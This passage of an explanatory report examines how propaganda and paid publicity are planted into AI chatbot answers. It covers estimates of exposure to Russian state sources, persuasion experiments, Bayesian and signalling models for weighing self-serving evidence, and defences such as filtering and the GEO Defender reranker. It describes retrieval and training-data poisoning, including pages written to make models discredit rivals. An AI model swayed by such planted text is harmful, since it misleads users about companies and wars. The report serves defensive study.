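Some smaller problems bias the estimates in the other direction. The post multiplies a survey of adults by whole populations, children included, and online surveys tend to over-represent people who use the internet heavily. The figures are also imprecise, because Newman and colleagues don't treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful, and the German share is only 4%. A change of two points either way would put Germany's total between 63,000 and 190,000. The survey also leaves out seven of the 27 EU states, including the Baltic countries, where interest in Ukraine is presumably high.

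The American Sunlight Project estimated the share of visits about Ukraine using Google Trends, which scores search topics against the most popular topic in a comparison. In its post's example, people search only for "Trump" and "FIFA World Cup". If the World Cup scores 100 and Trump scores 50, Trump makes up 50/150 of searches, or 33%. But the result depends on which topics are compared. Adding another topic that scores 100 would cut Trump's share to 20%, even if people searched for him as often as before. The method also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same news they look up on Google.

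The number of prompts per visit comes from a study by Nielsen Norman Group, which researches how people use software. It is an average for all subjects, and according to the post, people probably ask more questions about complex news. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT conversations run long on GLP-1 brands and side effects* cites an academic study of more than a million conversations, which averaged two to three exchanges. With that average, the German total implies that 7% to 11% of news visits concern Ukraine, which is believable during a war in Europe but hard to check.

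The final factor, 18%, is the weakest. It is the share of answers that cited at least one Russian state-attributed source in the audit by Maristany de las Casas. A third of the audit's questions were "malicious", and several of these began "I'm a journalist" and asked for evidence against Ukraine, which is not typical of people catching up on the news. Like any citation rate, the 18% also includes answers that don't accept the source's claims. The American Sunlight Project set out to measure exposure to "groomed outputs", but only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. Its post also misdescribes the 18% as Russia's share of the sources that chatbots cite.

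### What happens with a lower share

The total is proportional to each factor, so it is easy to recalculate. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. The table multiplies that number by lower shares, then repeats the calculation assuming one visit a week.

| Share of answers | What the share counts | One visit a month | One visit a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Answers citing a Russian state-attributed source, all questions | 504,000 | 2.2 million |
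| 11% | The same, neutral questions only | 308,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5% | Answers confirming a false Kremlin claim, in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues | 140,000 | 610,000 |
| 0.7% | Answers linking to the Pravda network, all questions | 19,000 | 81,000 |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. The 5% figure is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because every question in that audit was about a false claim. The 0.7% figure is very uncertain, because it is based on two links in 300 answers and assumes that the links appeared in separate answers.

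The American Sunlight Project calls its total of "at least 500,000" a "conservative baseline" and lists only reasons why it might be too low. The total may well be right for answers that cite Russian state sources, because the missing visits outweigh the inflated 18%, but it is probably far too high for answers that contain planted text. It also counts answers rather than people, so someone who asks three questions in a row could be counted three times.

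The post warns that German users could receive over 12 million such answers a year if 32% of Germans came to use chatbots for news. This figure is the current German estimate multiplied by eight. Chatbot use for news is growing, but more slowly than that. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, with much of the growth outside northern and western Europe. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

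### Visits from chatbots to Russian outlets

Visits from chatbots to websites are easier to count than the answers people see. Insight News Media studied eight Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites using data from SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic. It found that chatbots sent the sites at least 300,000 visits in the last three months of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). But the figures for individual sites add up to 278,300 visits plus four entries marked only as below 5,000, so the total must be under 298,300.

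RT received 98,400 of the visits, the news agency RIA Novosti 72,200 and the news site Lenta.ru 61,200. About three-fifths of all the visits went to four Russian-language sites. Roughly three-quarters of RIA's and Lenta's audiences are in Russia, so many of the visitors may have been Russians reading news in their own language. The Pravda network's site had fewer than 5,000 visits from chatbots, all from Claude, but these made up nearly 10% of its referrals from other sites.

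RT received very few visits from chatbots compared with its 123 million page views over the same three months. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) found that chatbots account for less than 1% of page views across the publishers that use its measurement service, so RT's low number doesn't show that chatbots were unusually good at avoiding it.

The eight sites received about 100,000 visits a month from chatbots worldwide, while the American Sunlight Project estimated about 500,000 affected answers a month in the EU alone. Dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of readers who click, because the visits covered every subject and country, and some may have come from users who already like RT and asked a chatbot for its latest stories.

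Many people also read an outlet's claims in a chatbot's answer without visiting its site. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reproduced material from sanctioned Russian outlets on request when Reporters Without Borders tested them in June and August 2026. In some cases they gave comprehensive summaries of the outlets' articles. SimilarWeb would record no visit from a person who read an outlet's account this way.

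Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, compared how many pages AI companies' crawlers requested with how many visitors their services sent back. In one week of June 2025, Anthropic's crawlers requested 70,900 pages for each visitor, while Mistral's requested 0.1. Visits can therefore greatly understate an AI company's use of a site. The ratios don't measure how many answers used a page, because crawlers can also copy pages for training.

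A click can even be a sign that the reader is suspicious. In the Reuters Institute survey, the most common reason for clicking through from a chatbot was wanting more detail, but chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. Traffic data counts a buyer who opens the "institute for ethical sourcing" page to see who runs it, but misses buyers who accept the chatbot's summary without clicking, even though the disguise works best on them.

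### Whether reading an AI answer changes opinions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles an ordinary search, described in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some participants saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others one that stressed harms, and a control group saw none.

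Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and those that stressed harms made them less favourable by 0.27. A shift of 0.25 would make the average reader of a favourable summary more favourable than about 60% of the control group, instead of 50%. The effect is modest, but it came from one short text on a page of other results.

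The effects on people's intentions and on their support for related policies were weaker. Summaries of harms shifted intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy support by 0.23. Summaries of benefits shifted them by 0.09 and 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. A direct comparison of the two kinds of summary found no significant difference, so these results aren't good evidence that criticism persuades better than praise.

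These figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve with one planted page. The control group saw no summary, whereas someone asking about the clothing manufacturer would get an answer with or without the planted text. A planted page that turned a critical answer into a favourable one might shift opinions by close to half a standard deviation, the gap between the two groups that saw summaries. A page that added one sentence of praise to a critical answer would presumably shift opinions much less.

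Favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. Xu and colleagues did not find this pattern in attitudes after people read summaries of harms, so it may not apply to smears. If it holds for descriptions of companies and states, an obscure manufacturer has more to gain from planted praise than Israel does, because many Americans already have firm views about Israel. People who trusted AI more were also generally easier to influence. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted the news chatbots provided, compared with 17% of non-users. The people most likely to see planted text in a chatbot's answer may therefore be easier to persuade than the average participant.

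Other experiments tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a trial with 5,198 people, some of whom talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it argued in favour of immigration. The chatbot typically wrote only 258 words, but the conversations moved opinions more than a placebo did. The effect was still measurable among the 3,412 people who completed a second survey five weeks later. Persuasion by humans worked about as well.

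Chatbots can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour in experiments that included petitions. It also cites earlier research in which effects on attitudes and behaviour did not always match, so a change in a poll may be smaller or larger than the change in behaviour.

In these experiments, a chatbot argued for one side throughout the conversation. An AI search answer usually presents a planted passage beside other sources, and the system has no instruction to defend it. The experiments show how persuasive a chatbot can be, but a campaign that gets its page cited probably has a smaller effect on opinions.

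Knowing that a foreign country is involved may not make readers much harder to persuade. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, then had it argue against each participant's initial view. The researchers kept only people who correctly remembered the chatbot's supposed nationality, and it made no difference to how well the chatbot persuaded them. But readers who ignore a label naming a model's country could still care about a notice that a government paid for an article.

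A change of opinion also doesn't prove manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how attitudes changed after 4,088 conversations with six language models and after deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue using balanced information. It treats a shift in the same direction as the informed citizens' as a sign of healthy influence. By that standard, a buyer who thinks better of the manufacturer after reading an accurate inspection report has not been harmed. But the conversations did not match the polls in every way. The polls reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no evidence that the conversations did.

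### American opinion of Israel

Axios followed its account of Parscale's campaign with a "reality check", citing a recent Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. The campaign didn't reverse the trend, but the poll can't show whether it had any effect, because nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

The effect of planted text would also be hard to see in a national poll. If one American in ten asked a chatbot about Israel during the year, a third of those people read an answer containing planted text, and one in 20 of those readers changed their minds because of it, the unfavourable share would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary poll can't detect a change that small, and news from Gaza could easily move opinion by several points in the other direction.

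Parscale's contract is aimed at young Americans, and a national average could hide any gains among them. The campaign could also have worsened opinions of Israel, since reports about front websites and a fake think tank gave people a new reason to distrust the country.

A rise in Israel's rating wouldn't have shown that the websites worked either. Parscale's firm also ran advertising and text-message campaigns, and a ceasefire or a change in American politics could have had more influence than all of them.

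## How far an actor's own publicity should change an assessment

Experiments can measure how much an AI answer changes readers' views, but not how much it should. A clothing manufacturer that once relied on forced labour may have reformed, or it may only have paid for more favourable text. An assessor, whether a person or an AI system, who never updates will judge a reformed company unfairly and on outdated information, but counting favourable pages will favour whoever publishes the most.

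A piece of text should change an assessment only to the extent that it would be more likely to exist if the company had reformed than if it had not. Most publicity would exist either way, so it should change an assessment very little.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that question into arithmetic. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

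new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a department store's buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the manufacturer has ended forced labour. Her odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She then finds a report in a trade journal that the practice has ended. Such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the practice has ended and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her new odds are 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%.

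She then finds nine more pages with the same news. If she treats all ten as independent, she multiplies her original odds by 3 ten times and becomes more than 99.9% certain. But if the nine pages are automatic copies of the first, they would have appeared whether the report was right or wrong, so she should stay at 43%.

The company could also have commissioned the journal's report. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the company would commission a favourable report whatever the truth, and a 50% chance that the journal would work honestly, as above. The probability of a favourable report is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the company has reformed, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it hasn't. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 4/3, so the buyer should raise their estimate that the company has reformed only from 20% to 25%.

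| What the buyer finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the practice has ended |
|---|---|---|
| One independent report | 3 | 43% |
| Ten copies, wrongly treated as independent | 59,049 | Over 99.9% |
| Ten copies, treated as one report | 3 | 43% |
| Text the company would publish either way | 1 | 20% |
| One report, with a 50% chance of a hidden commission | 4/3 | 25% |

The possibility of a hidden sponsor therefore removes most of the report's value, even if the journal was honest. The position paper *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* identifies undisclosed commercial influence on the evidence behind AI answers as one of GEO's two main dangers. Disclosure would let the buyer use 43% or 20%, whichever applied, and an honest journal would benefit as much as she would.

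The inputs are guesses, and another buyer might reasonably start at 40%. But buyers who start from different figures can still agree that the nine copies add no evidence.

### Copies and independent sources

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts whose arguments she can't judge. Counting how many people agree with each expert is a poor guide when one of them is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting is also a poor guide with rumours, because the fourth person to pass on a story usually knows no more about it than the first.

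Goldman used likelihood ratios to show when a second source adds something. Once the buyer has taken the first report into account, the second multiplies her odds by:

chance that the second source agrees, if the first report is true / chance that it agrees, if the first report is false

A website that reposts 40% of the press releases it receives, without checking any, is as likely to repost a false one as a true one. Its factor is 0.4/0.4, or 1, so a repost adds no evidence, even though the site doesn't repost everything. A newspaper that sends a reporter to the factories might confirm a true report 70% of the time and a false one 35% of the time. Its factor is 2, so its confirmation would raise the buyer's estimate from 43% to 60%.

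Sources that never read each other can still depend on a common third source, as when two newspapers rewrite the same news agency's story. Goldman thinks such dependence is widespread among people who work in the same field. He also concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Two reporters who visited the factories separately could therefore outweigh a hundred websites.

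Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that a dependent source can add evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copy can count if the copier is selective. A journal that reprints claims only from companies whose earlier claims proved accurate gives the buyer some evidence when it reprints this company's claim. The formula already accounts for this, because such a journal is more likely to reprint a true report than a false one, so its factor is above 1. An automated network that reposts everything makes no such selection.

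The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply, which is whether the agreement was predictable. If twenty thinkers were certain beforehand to agree, their shared opinion counts for no more than the opinion of one of them. Anyone who knew who owned twenty front sites could have predicted what the sites would publish about their owner. AI systems don't seem to apply this discount reliably, since in experiments planting a claim on three pages worked slightly better than planting it on one. Caixin Global describes the aim of flooding the web with false text as manufacturing consensus.

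### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nothing backs it up. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. The sender can credibly tell the receiver only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

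Suppose the share of the manufacturer's suppliers without forced labour is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The manufacturer wants the buyer to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, but no higher, because if she believed a higher figure she might order more than the clean suppliers can make. If the manufacturer gave an exact figure, she would expect an exaggeration and subtract 10 points, so it would exaggerate by more than 10.

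The company can credibly tell her only whether the share is above or below 30%. She will take "below" to mean about 15% and "above" to mean about 65%, the middle of each range. If the true share is 20%, the company wants her to believe 30%. Because 15% is closer to that than 65% is, it truthfully says "below". But if the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, she could not believe any message. The same is true of a company that wants to look as clean as possible, whatever the facts.

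An actor's own statements can still be useful evidence. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the view that statements are never credible when lying carries no direct penalty. A manufacturer, for example, has good reason to tell a buyer truthfully which of its factories makes raincoats, since both lose if she orders from the wrong one. Similarly, a candidate's website is a good source for what he promises, though not for whether he will do it.

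A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Cheap Talk*, lists longer exchanges, advice from additional experts, and contracts as ways to get more information out of a biased expert. The buyer could question the company about particular suppliers, consult a trade union, and insist on a contract that lets her cancel without paying if an inspector finds forced labour. Someone who reads a single AI answer does none of this, although follow-up questions can make up for some of it.

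### Costly signals

A company can make itself more credible by doing something that would cost an unreformed company more. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how employers can use education to identify productive workers. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer, and each unit of education costs them 1. More productive workers are worth 2, and each unit costs them half as much.

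Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs the more productive workers 0.75, so they get it, because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1. It costs the others 1.5, so they don't, because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

An article costs a reformed manufacturer and an unreformed one the same, so either can buy one. Unannounced inspections cost an unreformed company more. Suppose a reputation for reform is worth $1 million to either company, and accepting inspections costs the reformed one $100,000 in staff time. The unreformed company would lose $3 million in cancelled orders once the inspectors found the workers, so only the reformed company gains by agreeing to inspections.

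Large spending can be a signal in itself if honest actors gain more than dishonest ones from being believed. *Money Talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders could use free messages, visibly spend money for no purpose except to signal, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, which tended to fail only as the two sides' interests moved apart. Senders with good news then began to spend money to be believed. But this works only if the receiver can see the spending, and an actor that uses a front site to hide its identity also conceals what it spends.

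Reputation can replace a costly signal. Spence notes that someone who expects to return to the same market can gain by being accurate now, because people will believe him later. A newspaper is in that position, but the owner of an invented "institute for ethical sourcing" can abandon its name and start another institute for almost nothing.

### What silence reveals

Selective publicity can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because advertising law punishes lies. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

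Suppose inspectors have given every company a grade from 1 to 10, which each company may publish or keep secret. If buyers assume that silent companies are average, companies with above-average grades will publish. The remaining silent companies are then worse on average, so buyers lower their opinion of them, and the best of them publish too. This continues until every company has published except perhaps those with the lowest grade, which gain nothing by publishing.

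The result depends on the buyer knowing that the seller is withholding something. If the manufacturer announced an audit in March and never published the findings, its silence is a bad sign, but a small supplier's silence means very little if it has no website. An AI system can also mistake a newspaper's blocked pages for silence.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then shows her the most favourable ones, and she should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. An AI search tool creates a similar situation, because it passes only a few passages to the model.

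Who chooses the facts can matter more than the facts themselves. Suppose the manufacturer has 40 suppliers, of which 38 are clean if it has reformed and 12 if it hasn't. It publishes a truthful report on three clean suppliers. It could have found three whether or not it had reformed, so the buyer's estimate that it has reformed should stay at 20%. If an inspector had instead picked three suppliers at random and found them all clean, the estimate should rise to about 91%, because the chance of that result is about 85% if the manufacturer has reformed and 2% if it hasn't.

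### Evidence that separates reform from laundering

Reform and reputation laundering can produce the same press release, so an assessor has to look for other evidence that a reformed company can readily supply and an unreformed one can't.

Independent inspection is the best of these, provided that the inspectors choose the sites and can publish bad results. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could be partly because companies pay to study their more promising drugs. But if company-sponsored reports on factories were unfavourable as rarely, the buyer would learn little from one more favourable report.

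A reformed company therefore has a reason to give up control over its inspectors. The economist Eric Rasmusen finds that a biased person who relies on an intermediary to collect and report information does best if he cannot secretly pass his bias on to the intermediary. The manufacturer could let its customers choose the inspector and publish the inspector's contract. A company that launders its reputation instead needs an institute that looks independent but takes instructions.

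Admissions against interest also deserve weight. If the manufacturer names a supplier that used forced labour until March and says how many workers it affected, the admission is probably true, because a false one would expose the company to lawsuits without benefiting it. That doesn't automatically make the company's claim in the next paragraph, that the practice has ended, credible. Small concessions do little harm to the actor making them, so those in the Hanover Institute's reports are no reason to trust what it publishes about Gaza.

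Some conduct is hard to fake because it removes the benefit of the old practice. A company that hadn't reformed, for example, would lose profit by dropping its cheapest supplier or paying the back wages it owes. But the conduct has to match the claim. An expensive fire-safety certificate is no evidence about forced labour because, as Spence points out, something can signal one ability without signalling another.

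Records that outsiders can check are useful even to a buyer who never checks them, as long as somebody sometimes does. Critics can catch a lie in payroll files, shipping records or the names of new suppliers, but not in a statement like "we take workers' rights seriously". Promises with dates are useful for the same reason. Goldman observes that only experts can now say whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If the manufacturer promises to leave a supplier by June, an ordinary reporter can find out in July whether it did, and several kept promises would give the company a track record.

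The polish of an actor's publicity should count for almost nothing in an assessment. Goldman accepts that an expert who answers all her opponent's objections, when her opponent answers none of hers, is probably better informed. But Goldman also warns that well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are. Anyone can now use AI to produce a neatly organised report, with key findings and a bibliography, in minutes.

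The same reasoning applies to states. War crimes trials are slow, so the lack of verdicts, which the Hanover Institute stresses, is almost as likely if a state's forces committed war crimes as if they did not. It should therefore change an assessment very little. A government would provide much better evidence, whether for or against itself, by giving independent investigators access to sites, soldiers and orders.

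### A model of manipulated recommendations

Planted text can sometimes help buyers if they check products for themselves. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a model by Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan in which a firm's product has either high or low quality. High-quality products attract genuine praise online, while a low-quality firm gets little praise and must create its own, which the researchers call synthetic content. The AI system treats both genuine and synthetic praise as evidence and recommends a product once it has enough evidence.

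In the model, consumers use the recommendation only to discover products, then evaluate them with other sources. If they learn that the content was synthetic, they think worse of the product whatever its true quality. The effect of synthetic content depends on how bad the low-quality product is. If that product is very poor, synthetic content harms consumers, and good firms that use it risk being mistaken for bad ones. If the product is only moderately worse, synthetic content brings more acceptable products to consumers' attention, including good ones that few people had written about. A complete ban could therefore leave consumers worse off.

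This argument is reasonable for wristbands, but it depends heavily on people being able to check the recommendation later, because otherwise the recommendation decides the matter. A shopper can read other reviews and return the wristband. The department store's buyer can't see inside the factories, and a voter who asks about a war is even less able to check the answer.

The school also says that synthetic content, unlike a fake review, isn't meant to mislead consumers. Yet one of its examples is a firm that asks a question on Reddit and answers it from a second account. Readers would think a stranger had recommended the product. In the model, the benefit comes from making good products easier to find, which a firm could do by publishing accurate pages under its own name.

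### The cost of distrusting favourable text

Ignoring all favourable evidence about an actor with a bad record would also be a mistake, because the assessor could then never detect reform. Suppose that two manufacturers have both stopped using forced labour, and a buyer initially puts the probability that they have stopped at 20% for the one with the bad record and 80% for the one with the good reputation. If she ignores favourable evidence, the gap never closes. If random inspections of three suppliers at each company find no forced labour, and the other figures are the same, she should reach about 91% for the first and over 99% for the second.

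The policy would also remove a reason to reform, since a company that could never improve its reputation would save money by keeping the cheap supplier. A company with a long-standing good reputation could start using forced labour and keep that reputation without any new publicity.

Rivals would benefit as well. Some GEO sellers already offer to damage a client's competitors, and *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) showed that carefully written web pages can lead a model to discredit competing products. If the buyer discounts praise but takes criticism at face value, one hostile article lowers her estimate that the company has reformed from 20% to about 8%, because she thinks the article is three times as likely if it hasn't. If a rival would have paid for the article either way, her estimate should have stayed at 20%.

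Repeated criticism should be treated the same way as repeated publicity. A hundred reposts of one old exposé about a company's factories still count as one investigation, and it describes the factories as they were when the reporter visited. A language model trained on all hundred may give the exposé too much weight. The company would then have a legitimate complaint, even if its own press releases deserve little weight.

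If someone traces a fake institute to the manufacturer, the buyer should trust the company's other statements less. But the fake institute is better evidence about the company's honesty than about its factories, because a company that has reformed but still has a bad name also has a motive to cheat. And if planted praise automatically counted against whoever it praised, a rival could harm the manufacturer by planting clumsy praise for it. So the assessor needs evidence of who paid, such as a contract or an invoice.

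### When to report a dispute

A probability of 43% doesn't justify telling anyone that the company has reformed, or that it hasn't. The certainty a person needs also depends on what she is deciding. If a bad contract would cost the department store four times what a good one would earn it, the buyer should sign only if she is more than 80% sure. A shopper choosing a shirt might accept less. An AI system that gives both of them a one-word verdict decides for them how much certainty is enough, usually without information about the stakes.

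An AI system can often give a better answer by splitting the question. If it is clear whether the company ended a particular contract in March, the system should say so. Whether the company has "reformed" depends on what is happening at its other suppliers. A useful answer lets readers weigh the evidence without knowing any probability theory. It might read: "The company says it ended the contract in March. It paid for a report that found no forced labour at three suppliers it had chosen. No independent inspector has published findings since then."

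Presenting every disagreement as an open dispute would make AI systems easy for campaigns to manipulate, because an actor accused of something serious may need only to create doubt. Chatbots that listed Pravda pages among "conflicting reports" gave the network's claims undeserved credibility. Goldman similarly argues that creationists' views would deserve no more credence than those of evolutionary scientists, even if creationists outnumbered the scientists.

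Before an AI system reports a dispute about the facts, it should look for independent evidence on both sides. If a newspaper visited the factories and found forced labour, and forty websites repeat the company's denial, there are two sources, and only the newspaper is independent of the company. The answer should include the denial, because readers are entitled to know the company's response, but it should attribute the denial to the company and note that only the newspaper visited the factories. If a second newspaper visited and found no forced labour, the evidence would conflict, and the answer should include when each reporter visited and what they were able to see.

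## How developers detect and resist campaigns, and how well it works

A buyer can give less weight to ten favourable pages about a product if she knows that they are copies or that the manufacturer paid for them. An AI developer could build a system that does the same, but the system would first have to recognise such pages. So far, the defences with the best public results have mostly either depended on someone exposing the campaign first or demoted honest pages along with planted ones.

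### Filtering training data

Before training, a developer can drop pages from known campaign sites, remove duplicates and discard pages that look low-quality. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for this purpose. It expects small developers and those who release publicly downloadable models to be most exposed, because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

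These filters miss text that other sites have copied, and most of the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues found in a training set had been copied in this way. Filters can also remove text that a model needs. If a developer discarded every page containing the Kremlin's claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it would also discard the fact-checks that quote the claim.

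Outsiders can seldom measure how well a commercial developer's filters work. Completion tests like DFRLab's can show that a text got past the filters, but not how much other propaganda they removed.

### Excluding websites from retrieval

DFRLab considers retrieval easier to defend than training, because a developer can block a website when a user asks a question. The developer needs only the site's address and doesn't have to retrain the model.

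The Pravda network is a fairly easy target for this method. NewsGuard gives it a trust score of 7.5 out of 100, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). Some of its sites, such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com, share a parent address, so a single blocklist entry could cover them. But the network used about 150 domains, and its operators can register more.

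New sites are harder to block. The 37 political sites that NPR investigated all appeared on one day, seven weeks before the midterm elections, so a rating company would have had little time to assess them. Blocking a site also misses reposts of its articles elsewhere, such as the RT article that ChatGPT cited from an Azerbaijani website.

Zhang and colleagues tested a much broader block by stopping Co-STORM, one of their three research agents, from using eight sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. This prevents anyone from planting text through those sites, but it also removes ordinary people's accounts of products and services. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2.

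The reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes. A restaurant guide could lose every local diner's opinion and still score well. The block also doesn't stop front sites, which aren't on the list of eight.

### Demoting spam in search rankings

A search engine can also demote pages because of how their publishers behave, without judging whether each claim is true. Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems, and its definition now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land compared this wording with the earlier version, which mentioned only attempts to rank content highly.

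According to PPC Land (2026), Google's change on 15 May 2026 added no new rules and only clarified that its existing ones cover AI answers. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the change to a BBC investigation of how misleading pages influence answers from Google's AI and other chatbots.

Read literally, the definition could cover much honest GEO. For example, a manufacturer that adds headings to an accurate inspection report so that AI systems will cite it is trying to influence their answers. The policy then lists specific practices, and enforcement depends on how Google applies them.

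Google has used rules about publishers' conduct against state campaigns before. Between 2022 and late 2024, it blocked more than 1,000 sites linked to Glassbridge, the network of Chinese PR firms, citing deceptive behaviour and a lack of editorial transparency, according to Straight Arrow News' *More than 1,000 fake news websites removed in Google’s latest crackdown*. Such rules can be used to block a front site that publishes only true stories, but they could also lead to blocking a small local outlet that doesn't explain who runs it.

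A page removed from Google can still be in Common Crawl, where DFRLab later found Glassbridge sites, and in other companies' search tools. Removed sites also used to stay in Google's AI answers for a few days. Search Engine Roundtable reports that this delay seems to have ended, but the evidence is one consultant's tests.

### Detecting linked sites and manipulative pages

Investigators often find a network through technical records rather than its articles. The security firm VisionHeight and an outside specialist linked the 37 political sites through registration records and the digital certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. NPR reports that hundreds of articles had appeared in batches, which led VisionHeight to suspect that the operator had used AI to write them.

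The Guardian found that the Hanover Institute's first llms.txt file was the standard file of Res, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots. The institute later replaced the file and removed Res's name from its site.

A developer could search for signs like these automatically, but a careful operator could avoid detection by registering sites on different days and through different companies. A chain of real local newspapers might also launch many sites at once with the same design, and most of Res's customers are presumably ordinary businesses. These signs are therefore better grounds for investigation than for automatic removal.

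Automatic screening of individual pages has done poorly in tests. One common method looks for passages with high perplexity (improbable wording), which are often garbled. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones and found the planted text more fluent. A filter that removed improbable text would therefore tend to discard real users' comments and keep the planted advertisements.

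A developer could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. For Zhang and colleagues' agents, screening only the snippets from sites like Reddit would have increased the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would have increased it by 33% to 61%. The researchers didn't measure how many planted snippets this would catch.

If planted text is rare, even an accurate detector can remove more legitimate text than planted text. Suppose one page in 1,000 is planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 pages, it would flag 90 planted pages and 999 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged page in 12 would be planted. That share would be higher on a subject that campaigns target heavily, but a developer would still need to know how common planted text is there before deciding how strictly to filter.

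### Weighing sources while ranking and writing

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report much better results for GEO Defender, a system that changes both how a search engine ranks pages and how the model uses them. They assume the attacker can rewrite one web page but can't control the search engine or the model. The rewrite keeps the page's facts, so fact-checking the page wouldn't expose the manipulation. The defender can adjust the ranking and the model's instructions, but can't retrain the model that writes the answer.

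The researchers took 100 questions and collected ten web pages for each. They rewrote one page per question with each of seven methods, including AutoGEO and the original GEO techniques. They used 12 questions to build the defence and the other 88 to test it, for a total of 616 tests. Each test had one rewritten page and nine unaltered ones.

GEO Defender's first stage is a reranker that has learned to put rewritten pages lower. An ordinary reranker's scores can be converted into shares that add up to 100% across the ten pages. The researchers measured how much their training changed each page's share:

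correction = ln(share after training / share before training)

Suppose that the manufacturer's rewritten page starts with a 40% share and a newspaper's report with 20%. If training changes these to 10% and 35%, the corrections are about −1.39 and +0.56. Training tries to widen the gap between the two by minimising this penalty:

penalty = −ln σ(0.1 × (correction for the preferred page − correction for the rewritten page))

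Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With no gap the penalty is 0.69, and with the gap of 1.95 in this example it is 0.60. The preferred page is either the original version of the rewritten page or another relevant page. A further penalty applies if training treats these two unaltered pages differently, which discourages the reranker from promoting one of them just to beat the rewritten page.

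The reranker passes five of the ten pages to the answering model. The second stage is a list of written rules that the model receives with those pages. Another model wrote the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or rejected good pages, then revised them over several rounds. Some rules describe signs of manipulation, while others protect pages that merely look suspicious. The answering model uses the rules to decide whether to treat each page as normal evidence, keep it as a fallback or ignore it.

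The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column shows the number of citations of unaltered pages as a percentage of the number when none of the ten pages had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| A general warning in the model's instructions | 47.0% | 83.3% |
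| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

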